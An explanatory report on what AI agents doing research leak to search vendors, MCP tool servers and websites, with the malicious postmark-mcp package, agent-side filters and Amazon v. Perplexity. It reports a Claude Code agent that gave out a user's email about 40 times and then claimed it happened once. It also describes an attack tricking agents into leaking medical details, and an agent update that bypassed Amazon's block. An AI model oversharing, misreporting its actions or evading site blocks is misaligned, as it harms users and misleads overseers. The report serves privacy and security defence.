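Brave keeps a record of queries for up to 90 days for billing, troubleshooting and preventing abuse. Enterprise customers can choose zero data retention, subject to Brave's legal obligations. Brave's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), dated February 12, doesn't cover queries. Brave's position is that they aren't personal data because it can't identify the person a query relates to. If a regulator or court finds that some queries were personal data that Brave handled as a processor, Brave will apply the addendum to them.

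It may well need the fallback, because Brave's argument is mainly about who typed the query, and a query can also be about someone. If the agent reads the registry's answer and then searches for the name of one of Norsal's directors and the word "bankruptcy", the query concerns an identifiable person regardless of who sent it.

Exa's *Privacy Policy*, as of April 2026, takes the same position without the fallback. Exa does not treat queries as personal data and tells users not to put personal information in them. That instruction made more sense when people typed their own queries. An agent working on the analyst's question about who owns Norsal will probably search for the owners by name without consulting a privacy policy. Exa may use queries to improve its services. According to Exa's documentation as of December 4, 2026, only its Growth and Enterprise plans offer zero data retention.

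Under Tavily's *Privacy Policy* (last updated November 24, 2025), Tavily generally acts as a processor for corporate clients, but it may use portions of their queries to improve its answers to later ones unless the client's contract rules this out. Its owner, Nebius, advertises Tavily with zero-retention data handling, but the privacy policy doesn't promise this to customers in general. Under the policy, Tavily keeps personal information for as long as the customer has an account, or until someone validly asks for deletion or the company no longer needs it. Customers who choose Tavily for zero retention should make sure it is in their contract.

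| Service and date of terms | How long the vendor may keep queries | What else it may do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding with Bing, November 2025 | No period in the terms | Whatever Microsoft's privacy statement allows |
| Copilot Studio with Entra ID login, September 2026 | No period in the terms | Nothing beyond providing the service |
| Web IQ, October 2026 | No period in the terms | Whatever the Bing part of the privacy statement allows |
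| Grounding with Google Search, July 2026 | 3 days | Debugging |
| Web Grounding for Enterprise, July 2026 | As long as reasonably necessary to answer | No further use named |
| Grounding with Google Maps, July 2026 | 30 days, including prompts and answers | Debugging and testing |
| Brave, November 2026 | 90 days, or none for enterprise customers who choose that | Billing, troubleshooting, preventing abuse |
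| Exa, April 2026 | No fixed period; none with zero retention | Improving its services |
| Tavily, November 2025 | No fixed period | Improving its answers, unless the contract forbids it |

### Vendors that use another search engine

Even if a search vendor deletes every query, another company may still have a copy. Bryk (2025) writes in *Zero Data Retention across Exa Search Products* that most search vendors get their results from Google without an official connection. The vendor routes the query to an anonymous server somewhere in the world, which opens Google in a browser, enters the query and sends back the results. Google handles the query like any other search. The vendor can't promise zero retention for the whole chain because it doesn't control what Google keeps.

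Bryk works for Exa, which runs its own index, so the argument also promotes Exa's product. Brave, which also runs its own index, makes the same argument and claims to be the only search API with "true" zero data retention, although Exa offers zero data retention too. Neither company gives evidence for how many of its competitors work this way, but the reasoning holds for any vendor that does. Tavily says that when its own index can't find something, it may share the query with outside index providers, whose privacy policies then apply. It doesn't share the user's login details.

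Sending a search through a vendor has a small advantage for the user, since the search engine sees the vendor's server instead of the user's computer. It also adds another company that can read the query. A fault in ChatGPT in 2025 showed that queries can also reach parties outside this chain.

### ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console

Google Search Console shows website owners which Google searches their pages appeared in, usually as phrases of a few words. From September 2025, some owners also found whole paragraphs in their reports, sometimes more than 300 characters long, in which people asked for help with their relationships or businesses. Jason Packer, who runs the analytics consultancy Quantable, investigated with Slobodan Manić, a web consultant. Ashley Belanger reported their findings in Ars Technica that November.

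The strange queries began with the address of a page on OpenAI's website, openai.com/index/chatgpt. Packer and Manić traced this to a faulty prompt box on one ChatGPT page, and reconstructed the route as follows:

1. A user typed a prompt into the box. The page put its own address in front of the text.
2. A setting in the page's address told ChatGPT to search the web nearly every time, even for prompts that didn't need it.
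3. The prompt went to Google whole, where ChatGPT would normally have written a short query.
4. Google broke the web address into the words "openai", "index" and "chatgpt" and returned pages that ranked well for them.
5. Search Console reported the full query to the owners of those pages.

People's private problems turned up in the reports of unrelated websites because those sites ranked for the words in the prompt's address, whatever the rest of the prompt was about.

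An OpenAI spokesperson told Ars Technica that the company knew of the problem and had resolved a glitch that briefly affected how "a small number of search queries" were routed. OpenAI did not confirm that it takes results from Google.

Packer and Manić inferred that OpenAI scrapes Google, meaning that its software loads Google's ordinary results pages and copies them. They reasoned that searches through an official or private connection don't appear in Search Console, and the prompts did, so somebody must have entered them the way a person would. This is good evidence that the prompts reached Google as ordinary searches, but weaker evidence that OpenAI entered them, because it may have bought the results from a vendor of the kind Bryk describes. The Information had reported in August 2025 that OpenAI was using Google results from SerpApi, a scraping company.

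If the analyst had used the faulty box, the sentence "We could pay up to €300 million for Norsal" could have reached OpenAI, possibly a scraping company, Google, and every site owner whose page came up. The site owners would not have seen the analyst's name, but anyone at Norsal who read the sentence would still have known how to use it.

Parts of a conversation can also reach Search Console reports when nothing has malfunctioned. According to Google's help pages, a follow-up question in AI Mode, the chat version of its search engine, counts as a new query, and impressions and clicks in the new answer are recorded under that query. A site owner may therefore see a fragment such as "and who are its main lenders" without the question that came before. Google also describes a filter that withholds queries made by only a few people, which should catch most fragments that could identify someone.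 But the long ChatGPT prompts of 2025 got through, so the filter is not dependable.

### Running the search from an enclave

A contract limits what a vendor may do with a query it has read, while technical methods can prevent some of the parties from reading the query.

An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that the company operating the machine can't look inside. When a search service uses an enclave, the processor measures the program loaded into it and signs the measurement with a key built into the chip. The user's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the program the operator has published. If they match, the software sends the query through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The program in the enclave forwards the query to a search vendor and returns the results through the same connection.

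The enclave operator can see that the analyst is using the service, and when, but can't read the query. The search vendor can read the query, as in any other search, but can't see who sent it, because requests from all of the operator's users come from the operator's account and address. The more users the operator has, the harder it is to tell who sent a query. If it has only three customers and one is a battery maker, the arrangement does little to hide who sent a query about batteries.

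Vendors' contracts may prohibit more extensive disguises. Microsoft forbids customers to obscure the source of queries from their application, and Tavily's *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers to conceal their identity. An operator that openly uses its own account isn't obviously breaking either rule, but it should check with the vendor first.

Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attack. The TEE.fail paper, published in October 2025, showed that a device costing less than $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory, could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves, including keys used to sign measurements. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass for an enclave. The attack requires access to the hardware, which the operator or the data centre it rents from has, even though the enclave is supposed to keep the operator out.

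### Private information retrieval

Private information retrieval hides the query from the database's operator. Chor, Goldreich and colleagues introduced it in 1995 in *Private Information Retrieval*. Their simplest method needs two servers that hold identical copies of the database and don't share what they receive.

Suppose a registry has four company records, each four bits long:

| Record | Content |
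|---|---|
| 1 | 0110 |
| 2 | 1011 |
| 3 (Norsal) | 0001 |
| 4 | 1100 |

The agent needs to retrieve record 3 without revealing this to either server. For each record, it chooses at random, with even odds, whether to include it in a list. Suppose the list contains records 1 and 4. The agent sends this list to server A. For server B, it adds record 3 to the list if it is missing and removes it if it is present. Server B therefore receives a list of records 1, 3 and 4.

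Each server combines the records on its list using XOR (⊕), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.

Server A: 0110 ⊕ 1100 = 1010

Server B: 0110 ⊕ 0001 ⊕ 1100 = 1011

The agent combines the two answers:

1010 ⊕ 1011 = 0001

XORing the two answers gives Norsal's record, record 3, because it is the only record that went into just one of them. Records 1 and 4 went into both, and XOR cancels anything that occurs twice.

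Neither list on its own reveals which record the agent wants. Server A's list was made by coin tosses, so all 16 possible lists are equally likely whichever record the agent wants. Server B's list is the same except for one entry, and changing one entry of a random list gives another equally random list. But anyone who compares the two lists can see that they differ at record 3, the one the agent wants. The method therefore works only if the servers don't share their lists, which is hard to count on if one company runs both.

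For *n* records of *ℓ* bits each, the agent sends *n* bits to each of the two servers and gets *ℓ* bits back from each, a total of 2*n* + 2*ℓ* bits. With four records of four bits, that is 16 bits, the same as downloading the whole database. But with a million records of 10 kilobytes each, the agent sends 250 kilobytes and receives 20 kilobytes, while the whole database is 10 gigabytes. Chor and colleagues also found methods that send less.

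The servers' work is harder to reduce. Each list contains half of the records on average, so for every lookup the two servers together read about as many records as the database holds, while an ordinary database reads one. Beimel, Ishai and Malkin proved in 2000 that the servers can't read fewer on average unless they prepare the database in advance.

The method fetches a record whose number the agent already knows, but a web search also has to find which records are relevant. *Private Web Search with Tiptoe* (Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does both. Tiptoe turns each page and each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's. The user's software encrypts the query's numbers with a limited kind of homomorphic encryption, which is fast enough here because comparing lists of numbers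 takes relatively little computing. Tiptoe doesn't need two separate companies or an enclave.

Tiptoe searched 360 million web pages in 2.7 seconds on a cluster of 45 servers. One query took 145 core-seconds of computation, equivalent to one processor core running for 145 seconds. It also used 56.9 mebibytes of traffic, about three-quarters of which the system could send before the user typed anything. The three Norsal searches would need 435 core-seconds and about 171 mebibytes.

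Tiptoe's results were also worse than those of a leading search method without privacy protection. On a standard test, it put the best page at position 7.7 on average, compared with 2.3 for the other method. Tiptoe handles general ideas such as "knee pain" well, but does less well on exact strings such as a street address. It therefore doesn't suit the Norsal study, where every query contains a rare company name. It would probably work better for "sodium-ion cathode materials", but the battery maker has the least reason to hide that search.

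## Third-party tool servers

When the agent looks up Norsal in the company registry, it sends a tool server one short message, far less than the model host receives. But tools often require the user to sign in, so the company that runs the registry tool may know the analyst's name, which a search vendor working for ChatGPT or Claude usually doesn't.

The registry tool in the Norsal study uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers were downloading MCP's main software kits almost half a billion times a month when the project released its latest revision on July 28 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

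### Host, client and server

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles: host, client and server. The host is the agent's software, such as a desktop chat app, not the company whose computers run the model. Servers offer the tools. The host starts a separate client for each server, and each client exchanges messages only with its own server. If the analyst's agent can use both the company registry and the battery maker's calendar, the host runs two clients, and the registry has no connection to the calendar.

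By design, servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the agent's software should pass each server only what it needs. But the model has access to the whole conversation when it writes the arguments of each call, and the protocol has no way to check whether those arguments contain more than the tool needs.

Before the first call, the agent's software usually requests a list of tools from the server. The list gives each tool's name, a description and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The software adds the list to the prompt so that the model can supply the right arguments, such as a company name for the registry. This exchange reveals little about the task, because the request is the same whatever the task is.

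Until July 2026, a connection began with a handshake, in which the agent's software sent the server its name, its version and a list of the optional features it supported. The server could then assign a session ID, which the software included in every later call. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision removed both the handshake and the session ID. The software now sends the handshake details with each call.

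### The call to the company registry

The sixth message of the Norsal study, modelled on an example in the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, would look like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: registry.example
Authorization: Bearer analyst-access-token
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_company_record

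{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_company_record",
    "arguments": {
      "company": "Norsal",
      "sections": "directors, owners, loans"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "research-agent",
        "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
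        "elicitation": { "form": {} }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The lines above the blank line are headers, and the rest is the body. The registry can learn the following from the call:

| Part of the call | What it tells the registry |
|---|---|
| Access token | Which account is asking |
| Tool name and arguments | The user wants Norsal's directors, owners and loans |
| Client information | The name and version of the agent's software |
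| Client capabilities | The software can show the user a form |
| Arrival | The time, 10:04:30, and the sender's network address |

The call does not contain the €300 million ceiling, the three searches or the two page visits. But if the account belongs to an analyst at a battery maker, a registry employee could guess from the request for owners and loans that a takeover is under discussion.

The name of the agent's software is optional, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol doesn't verify it. The name can still reveal who the user is. For example, a battery maker that names its in-house agent after itself sends its own name with every call.

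Without session IDs, a server can link calls just as well by using an account token. A server without accounts can return a handle, such as a lookup number, for the model to include in its next call. The agent's software may also attach a trace ID, which developers use to follow one operation through several systems. If the software sent the same trace ID to two servers, their operators could match the calls by comparing logs.

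The tool's name appears in a header as well as in the body. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless Updates* explains that this lets a gateway in front of the server route and log calls without reading the body. A server's developer can also mark arguments to be copied into headers. If the registry marked the company name, the headers would include "Mcp-Param-Company: Norsal", and a gateway could log the name without reading the body. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises developers not to mark sensitive arguments. HTTPS encrypts the headers too, so an internet provider still can't read them, but a gateway that decrypts the traffic can.

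### How a server can ask for more

The simplest way for a server's operator to collect extra information is to add an argument to the tool. If the registry's schema had a field called "purpose", the model would probably fill it with something like "due diligence before an acquisition", and the analyst might never notice.

A server can also question the user openly, through a feature called elicitation:

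1. The server answers the tool call with "input_required" and a form.
2. The agent's software shows the user the form and identifies the server that sent it.
3. The user fills in the form, declines or closes it.
4. The software sends the original call again, with the user's response attached.

The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) lets servers use forms in the agent's software to ask users for a name or an email address, but forbids using those forms for passwords, keys or payment details. To collect a password, the server has to send the user a link to a web page, so the password doesn't pass through the agent's software or the model. However, the user's browser contacts that page directly, which could reveal the user's network address to a server that had previously seen only the agent platform's address.

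In sampling, the server sends a prompt to the user's model and gets the model's answer back. In the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a server could ask the agent's software to add context from "all servers" to that prompt. A registry could in principle have used this to obtain an answer that drew on the analyst's calendar. The revision discouraged the setting and recommended letting users review both the prompt and the answer. Another feature, roots, gives servers a list of folders the agent is working with. The Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) tells developers not to add sampling or roots to new software. Both will remain in the protocol until at least July 2027, so older software may continue to offer them.

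### Where the server runs

An MCP server can run on the user's own computer. If a local server searched a copy of the company register stored there, the name Norsal would not leave the machine. But a local server may need an outside service. If the server fetches the record from the registry over the internet, the registry receives the name and the battery maker's network address.

A vendor can also run a server for its own product. The call then goes to a company the user probably already has an account and a contract with.

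Other servers pass calls on to another service. Suppose a firm offers a single tool for searching the company registers of thirty countries. When the analyst searches for Norsal, both the firm and the register that answers receive the name. The same happens when an agent reaches a search vendor through a tool server. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* rules out forwarding the analyst's token to the register, so the register would see either the firm's own account or one that the analyst had linked separately. If it sees only the firm's account, it doesn't learn who asked.

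Companies that supply services to a tool server's operator can also see an agent's calls. The developers quoted in the Model Context Protocol project's July announcement include Enrico Toniato, whose company hosts thousands of MCP servers, and Paul D'Ambra, whose company provides analytics on how people use its customers' tools. The agent's software doesn't have to name either company.

### Three data statements

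Three companies that run MCP servers for their own products have published statements on what they do with the calls. CloudBees makes tools for building and releasing software, DomainTools sells information about internet domains to security teams, and OpusDNS lets customers manage their domain names. The statements are undated, and none specifies how long the company keeps its logs.

| Company | What it records | Stated purpose or limit |
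|---|---|---|
| CloudBees | All MCP activity, under the user's account | Audit and compliance |
| DomainTools | Customers' queries | Only for support issues that customers report; no training of its risk models |
| OpusDNS | The request line, source address and timing, plus the account's API request history | The MCP server does not log arguments, apart from an optional label on bulk jobs |

CloudBees' *Understanding MCP privacy and data handling* gives the clearest account of what a tool server can and can't see. CloudBees sees the tool's name, the arguments and the user's account, but not the prompt or the rest of the conversation, except for any text the agent puts in the arguments. The paper also recommends giving the agent a separate service account. If the registry allowed this, it would know that the battery maker had asked about Norsal but not which employee had asked.

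DomainTools' *MCP Server FAQ* says that the company logs queries, but only to investigate and resolve support issues. This could mean that DomainTools records a query only after a complaint, or that it records every query and consults the log only after a complaint. The second is more likely, because the company can't know in advance which query will lead to a support issue. A customer worried about theft or a court order should assume that the log is complete.

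A provider's promise about data handling may cover only one part of its system. According to OpusDNS's *Data handling*, its MCP server logs the request line, which includes the path but no arguments. Every MCP tool uses the same path, so this log reveals little more than that someone at a certain address made a call. But the server then forwards the call to the OpusDNS API, where it appears in the account's request history like any other. OpusDNS does not specify how much of each request that history contains.

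OpusDNS also warns that when an agent reads a domain owner's contact details, the name, postal address and phone number enter the model's context and are then subject to the AI company's terms. To limit this, OpusDNS offers one tool that returns only counts and another that returns only the fields the agent requests. It expects an agent left to itself to read more than its user would have.

### Arguments that carry more than the tool needs

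A model that has just read a long conversation has enough material to fill in every field of a tool call, including optional fields of the kind people tend to leave empty on a form. It may also write more than the tool needs in the required fields.

*Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026), a five-minute talk given on June 2 at the privacy engineering conference PEPR, studied what a prototype smart-home agent sends to outside services. In its example, a user asks about the weather at their doctor's office. Even if the agent runs entirely in the user's home, it sends the office's exact coordinates to a weather company, which could work out from repeated requests when the user sees a doctor.

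In preliminary tests, most of the agent's calls leaked personal or sensitive information through their arguments. The talk's abstract doesn't give the final percentage or the number of calls, and one prototype can't show how common the problem is in commercial products. A smart-home agent also handles more location and health data than an agent that studies companies. The mechanism is still convincing, because the weather company receives much more detail than it needs. Coordinates with four decimal places locate a place to within about 11 metres from north to south. Coordinates with one decimal place locate it to within about 11 kilometres, which is precise enough for most forecasts.

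A journalist at OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, described asking Claude Code in 2026 to find scholarly papers for a story and download any free copies. After finishing, Claude Code reported that one of its agents had given the journalist's email address to a paper-search service. It said that nobody had told the agent to do this and that it had happened only once.

The journalist checked the logs and found the email address in about 40 calls. One service, which the article does not name, requires an email address, and the journalist found no way to have the service delete it. Two other recipients, the research databases OpenAlex and Crossref, don't require an address but handle requests somewhat faster if they get one.

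The databases could use the email address to connect a reporter to the subject of an unpublished story, whereas the searches would have been anonymous without it. The agent may have added the address because programmers often include one in such requests to get better service. The journalist calls the agent's claim that this happened only once a lie. It could also have been a miscount, but the user was misinformed either way, and the other calls appeared only in the logs.

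These requests went to the databases' ordinary programming interfaces, but an optional "email" field in an MCP tool would encourage the same behaviour. In the Norsal study, filling it in would put the analyst's email address in the same request as the name of the takeover target.

Telling the agent to be careful helps only partly. The OhmyNews article cites a 2024 Stanford study in which GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B leaked private information in about three in ten cases despite such an instruction. Both models are long out of date, but in newer work, discussed below, agents with written privacy rules also disclosed private information when someone tried to trick them.

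### The postmark-mcp package

A tool server may receive too much data by accident, but a dishonest server can also misuse the data it needs to do its job. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. Somebody had copied Postmark's own code and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages. Postmark had not put its server on npm and had nothing to do with the package.

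The Postmark-MCP package worked as advertised for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17 according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, secretly copied every outgoing email to an address outside Postmark. The agent saw only that its email had been sent.

Koi, which sells protection against malicious packages, estimated that this one stole 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 weekly downloads and assumed that a fifth were in active use, which gives about 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi acknowledges that this is a guess, and it is probably too high. ThaiCERT counted only 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared, so 1,500 looks more like one busy week than a steady rate. Installations that stayed on an earlier version did not copy any emails.

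Removing the package from npm did not uninstall it from computers that already had it, so those running the malicious version could keep copying mail.

The server ran on the user's side and did not need to see the conversation or other servers' traffic. The emails themselves were the valuable part, so the theft would have succeeded even if MCP's separation between servers had worked perfectly. A dishonest registry tool could likewise sell the fact that a battery maker had looked up Norsal.

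### What registry review and argument filtering catch

The official MCP Registry, a public directory of servers, checks that a publisher owns the GitHub account or domain under which it lists a server. This prevents an impostor from publishing under Postmark's domain, but not from using a similar name under its own account. The registry leaves code scanning to package libraries such as npm and to other directories. It removes malware, but under its moderation policy users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". A listing therefore gives users very little information about what a server does.

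Docker, which makes tools for packaging software, goes further in its own catalogue by tying each local server to one exact version of the code and using AI to review changes before they reach users. This addresses the kind of attack seen with postmark-mcp, a malicious update to a package that people already trusted. The review could still miss a malicious line. If a server runs on its operator's machines, the operator can change the code at any time without publishing an update for anyone to review.

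OpenAI reviews the tools themselves. Its plugin rules forbid tools to request the full conversation or extra fields "just in case", but a tool may ask for a brief statement of the user's intent when that improves the result. A reviewer could reject a registry tool that required the whole chat but might well approve one with a "purpose" field. OpenAI also refuses plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors to another company's service. Developers must publish a privacy policy that lists the categories of recipients, so the analyst might learn that "data providers" receive the calls but not which providers. The review can catch a tool that requests too much data, but it can't show what the operator later does with the arguments.

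Filtering happens on the user's side, before each tool call is sent. Shabista and colleagues built a filter that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and replaces precise details with more general ones. They aimed to greatly reduce leaks with little loss of usefulness, but the abstract doesn't report whether they succeeded.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate filter called FlowSeal, which labels private records by owner. When the agent tries to write or share something, FlowSeal holds the call while a language model compares its content with the labelled records. This model doesn't see the agent's conversation, so an outsider who has manipulated the agent there can't manipulate the filter in the same way.

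In one attack used to test the FlowSeal defence, an outsider creates a shared page with one section filled in and another left blank for the agent. The agent treats this as ordinary teamwork and writes someone's medical details into the blank section. FlowSeal cut the leak rate for this attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. Under another defence, which instructed the model to follow a strict consent procedure, the agent leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items across the three new attacks. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. In a test with a real agent connected to Gmail and Notion, the leak rate for another of the attacks was 34.7% under an earlier defence and zero under FlowSeal.

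These results are strong against outsiders who try to trick an agent, but Shim and colleagues assume the tools are honest. FlowSeal would have examined an email on its way to postmark-mcp, found an acceptable recipient and let it through, because the server added the hidden recipient afterwards. For the same reason, the user would have noticed nothing wrong on the confirmation screen that the Model Context Protocol recommends showing before a call. Another limit is that FlowSeal checks calls that write or share, so a plain lookup in a company registry might pass unchecked.

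A filter could stop the agent from adding the analyst's email address or the price ceiling to the registry call, but it can't remove the name Norsal, because the registry needs the exact company to look up. A weather service, by contrast, can work with a rough location because nearby places have similar weather. To keep the name from the registry, the battery maker would have to download the whole register, if the registry allows that, and let the agent search the copy.

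## Website operators

The operator of a tool server can often tell whose account a call comes from. The operator of an ordinary website usually can't, but receives the full address of every page the agent requests from the site and decides what the agent finds there. One of the two websites in the Norsal study belongs to Norsal, the company that would gain most from learning the battery maker's plans.

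### One line in Norsal's log

Web servers normally add a line to a log for each request. In a common format that the server programs Apache and nginx can both produce, the agent's visit to the investor page might look like this:

```
198.51.100.24 - - [02/Dec/2026:10:03:20 +0100] "GET /investors/annual-report-2025 HTTP/1.1" 200 2481736 "-" "research-agent/1.0"
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 198.51.100.24 | The network address that sent the request |
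| Two dashes | Empty places for an old identification service and for a username |
| 02/Dec/2026:10:03:20 +0100 | The time and time zone |
| GET /investors/annual-report-2025 HTTP/1.1 | A request to read a page, the page's path and the version of the web protocol |
| 200 | The server found the page and sent it |
| 2481736 | The size of the reply in bytes |
| "-" | The referrer, meaning the page that led to this one; here there is none |
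| "research-agent/1.0" | The user-agent, a label for the visiting software |

The address here is the agent platform's. A local agent would leave the battery maker's instead.

The log line doesn't include the analyst's question, the searches or the visit to the patent office's website. The patent office's log is more revealing because it would include "applicant=Norsal".

A real study of Norsal would probably leave several entries in its server log. If a visitor opened the annual report and then went straight to the list of shareholders and the terms of Norsal's loans, that would suggest the visitor was a potential buyer.

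### Referrers and tracking tags

The referrer is empty in this line because the agent's software requested the report directly. Browsers fill it in when someone follows a link, and the same happens when an agent operates a browser and clicks on links. The page that contains the link can set a referrer policy, which controls how much of its own address the browser passes on. Three of the available policies are:

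| Policy | What the next site receives |
|---|---|
| no-referrer | Nothing |
| strict-origin-when-cross-origin, the usual default | The full address within the same site, but only the domain when the link leads to another site |
| unsafe-url | The full address |

Suppose the agent clicks from the patent office's results to Norsal's website. Under the default policy, Norsal learns that the visitor came from the patent office. Under "unsafe-url", it also receives "applicant=Norsal", so it knows the visitor has been looking through its patents.

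Some large sites use the loosest policy. The Next Web, a technology news site, uses it on the page where it published Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). When a browser follows a link from that page to another site, it sends that site the full address of the article.

The same page loads Google Tag Manager, which site owners use to add tracking tags. A tracking tag is code, usually from another company, that runs in the visitor's browser and reports the visit to that company. It can send the page's full address, the referrer, the screen size and the language, often with a cookie identifier that links the visit to earlier ones. Tags normally run when an agent operates a full browser, but not when it only downloads the page's text. A company with tags on many sites could therefore follow an agent that uses a full browser from one site to the next.

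The analyst can also reveal the research after the agent has finished. If the answer cites Norsal's annual report and the analyst clicks the citation, the analyst's own browser opens the page, so Norsal receives the battery maker's network address even if the platform did all the earlier fetching. The referrer may be the platform's domain, and some platforms add their name to the links in their answers. From one such entry in its server log, Norsal could work out that somebody at the battery maker had been asking an AI system about it.

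### Who else has the log line

Many websites use a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers sit between the site and its visitors, keep copies of pages and block attacks. The visitor's encrypted connection ends at the CDN, which has to decrypt the request to find out which page to return. The CDN can therefore read every field that Norsal's server would log. If it already has a copy of the annual report, it can answer without contacting Norsal, and its log may be the only record of the visit.

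A large CDN also serves many unrelated sites. If Norsal and the patent office used the same one, its logs would show both visits, 32 seconds apart and from the same address, while each site's operator could see only the visit to its own site.

### How a site recognises an agent

Site owners can most easily recognise an agent by its user-agent, a label it sends with its requests. They can use these labels in robots.txt, a public file, to ask specific programs to stay away from some or all of a site, though nothing forces a program to obey. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) counted the rules in Amazon's file on September 22 and found that Amazon asked 99 named agents to stay off the whole site, including ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot and GoogleAgent-Shopping. Amazon had no rule for Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched that month,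 because Meta's documentation gives no label for it.

Any program can send a false label, so some platforms publish the ranges of network addresses that their agents use. If a visitor has the label "research-agent" but an address outside those ranges, the site can treat it as an impostor. This check doesn't work for an agent on the analyst's computer, which shares an address with the other devices in the office.

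Web Bot Auth, a scheme for signing requests, doesn't depend on addresses:

1. The platform creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it publishes on its own domain.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign a few details, such as the website's domain and an expiry time.
3. It adds the signature to the request, along with a pointer to the public key.
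4. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

An impostor can't produce a valid signature without the private key. A signature copied from another request works only for the same domain and only until it expires.

If an agent doesn't declare itself, a site can look for a fingerprint, a combination of technical details that distinguishes one kind of software from others. These include the browser's version, its fonts and graphics, and the way it opens an encrypted connection. The site can also look for behaviour that would be unusual in a person, such as jumping straight to a button without moving the mouse or pausing to read, or filling in a long form in a second.

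Amazon used a digital fingerprint to block Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in agent that can shop for its user. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Perplexity then released an update that bypassed the block. In September 2026, Amazon also blocked Muse, which Amazon says doesn't identify itself while browsing. So a large retailer can detect some undeclared agents, at least for a while. These cases don't show what share of undeclared agents Amazon detects, because it can't count the ones it misses.

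### When the site knows the user

Norsal can recognise the platform without knowing who the user is. If the platform has millions of customers, a valid signature shows only that one of them, or the platform itself, was interested in the annual report. But if the battery maker ran its own agent and signed requests with a key published on its own domain, every visit would identify the company.

When an agent works inside an account where the user has signed in, the website operator can identify the user without knowing that an agent is involved. Amazon, for example, knows the customer's name, delivery address and past orders, but may not know whether the customer or software is clicking. Meta said in September 2026 that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". Search Engine Journal concludes that the website records an ordinary customer session.

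A locally run agent can reveal its user through its network address or a cookie from an earlier visit. For the Norsal study, it would be safest to let the platform fetch public pages without signing in. If Norsal's annual report required free registration and the agent used the analyst's account, the site could link the visit to the analyst despite the platform's shared addresses.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

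Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet's agent, which Perplexity calls the Assistant. Judge Smith (2026) describes how the Assistant works in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. Comet runs on the user's machine, but when the user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Perplexity can therefore receive pictures of what Amazon shows to a signed-in customer.

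Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not welcome in its store, and repeated this after the launch. The dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent identifying the Assistant, which would have let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the user-agent after Amazon first succeeded in blocking the Assistant.

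Amazon argues that outside applications that shop for customers should "operate openly" and accept a store's decision not to take part. Its spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which deal with airlines. Amazon also says that agents bring security risks and may not find its customers the best price or delivery option. Its legal argument was that Perplexity is responsible for what its Assistant does in the store, because the Assistant acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers.

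Perplexity responds that the Assistant is the user's tool. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details without making Apple a visitor to the store. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, agrees that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Perplexity also questions Amazon's motives. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, it said that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

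Both comparisons are incomplete. The Assistant works in the customer's account, whereas a delivery app deals with the restaurant in its own name. The Assistant also decides which product to open next, unlike Safari.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge who had called the case close ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of the store while it continued. The appeals court suspended the order during the appeal and overturned it on August 4. Smith reasoned that the CFAA applies to a person or company that "accesses" a computer, meaning gains entry to it. On the evidence before the court, only the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, and the court held that this did not count as entry.

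Earlier cases didn't settle the point. In 2016, the same court held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, but the court assumed without examining the question that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. In 2022, a lower court found no access when a browser extension passively collected what Facebook sent to its users, but the Assistant does more than that. Because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, the court resolved any doubt in Perplexity's favour. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make criminals of shoppers who used the Assistant.

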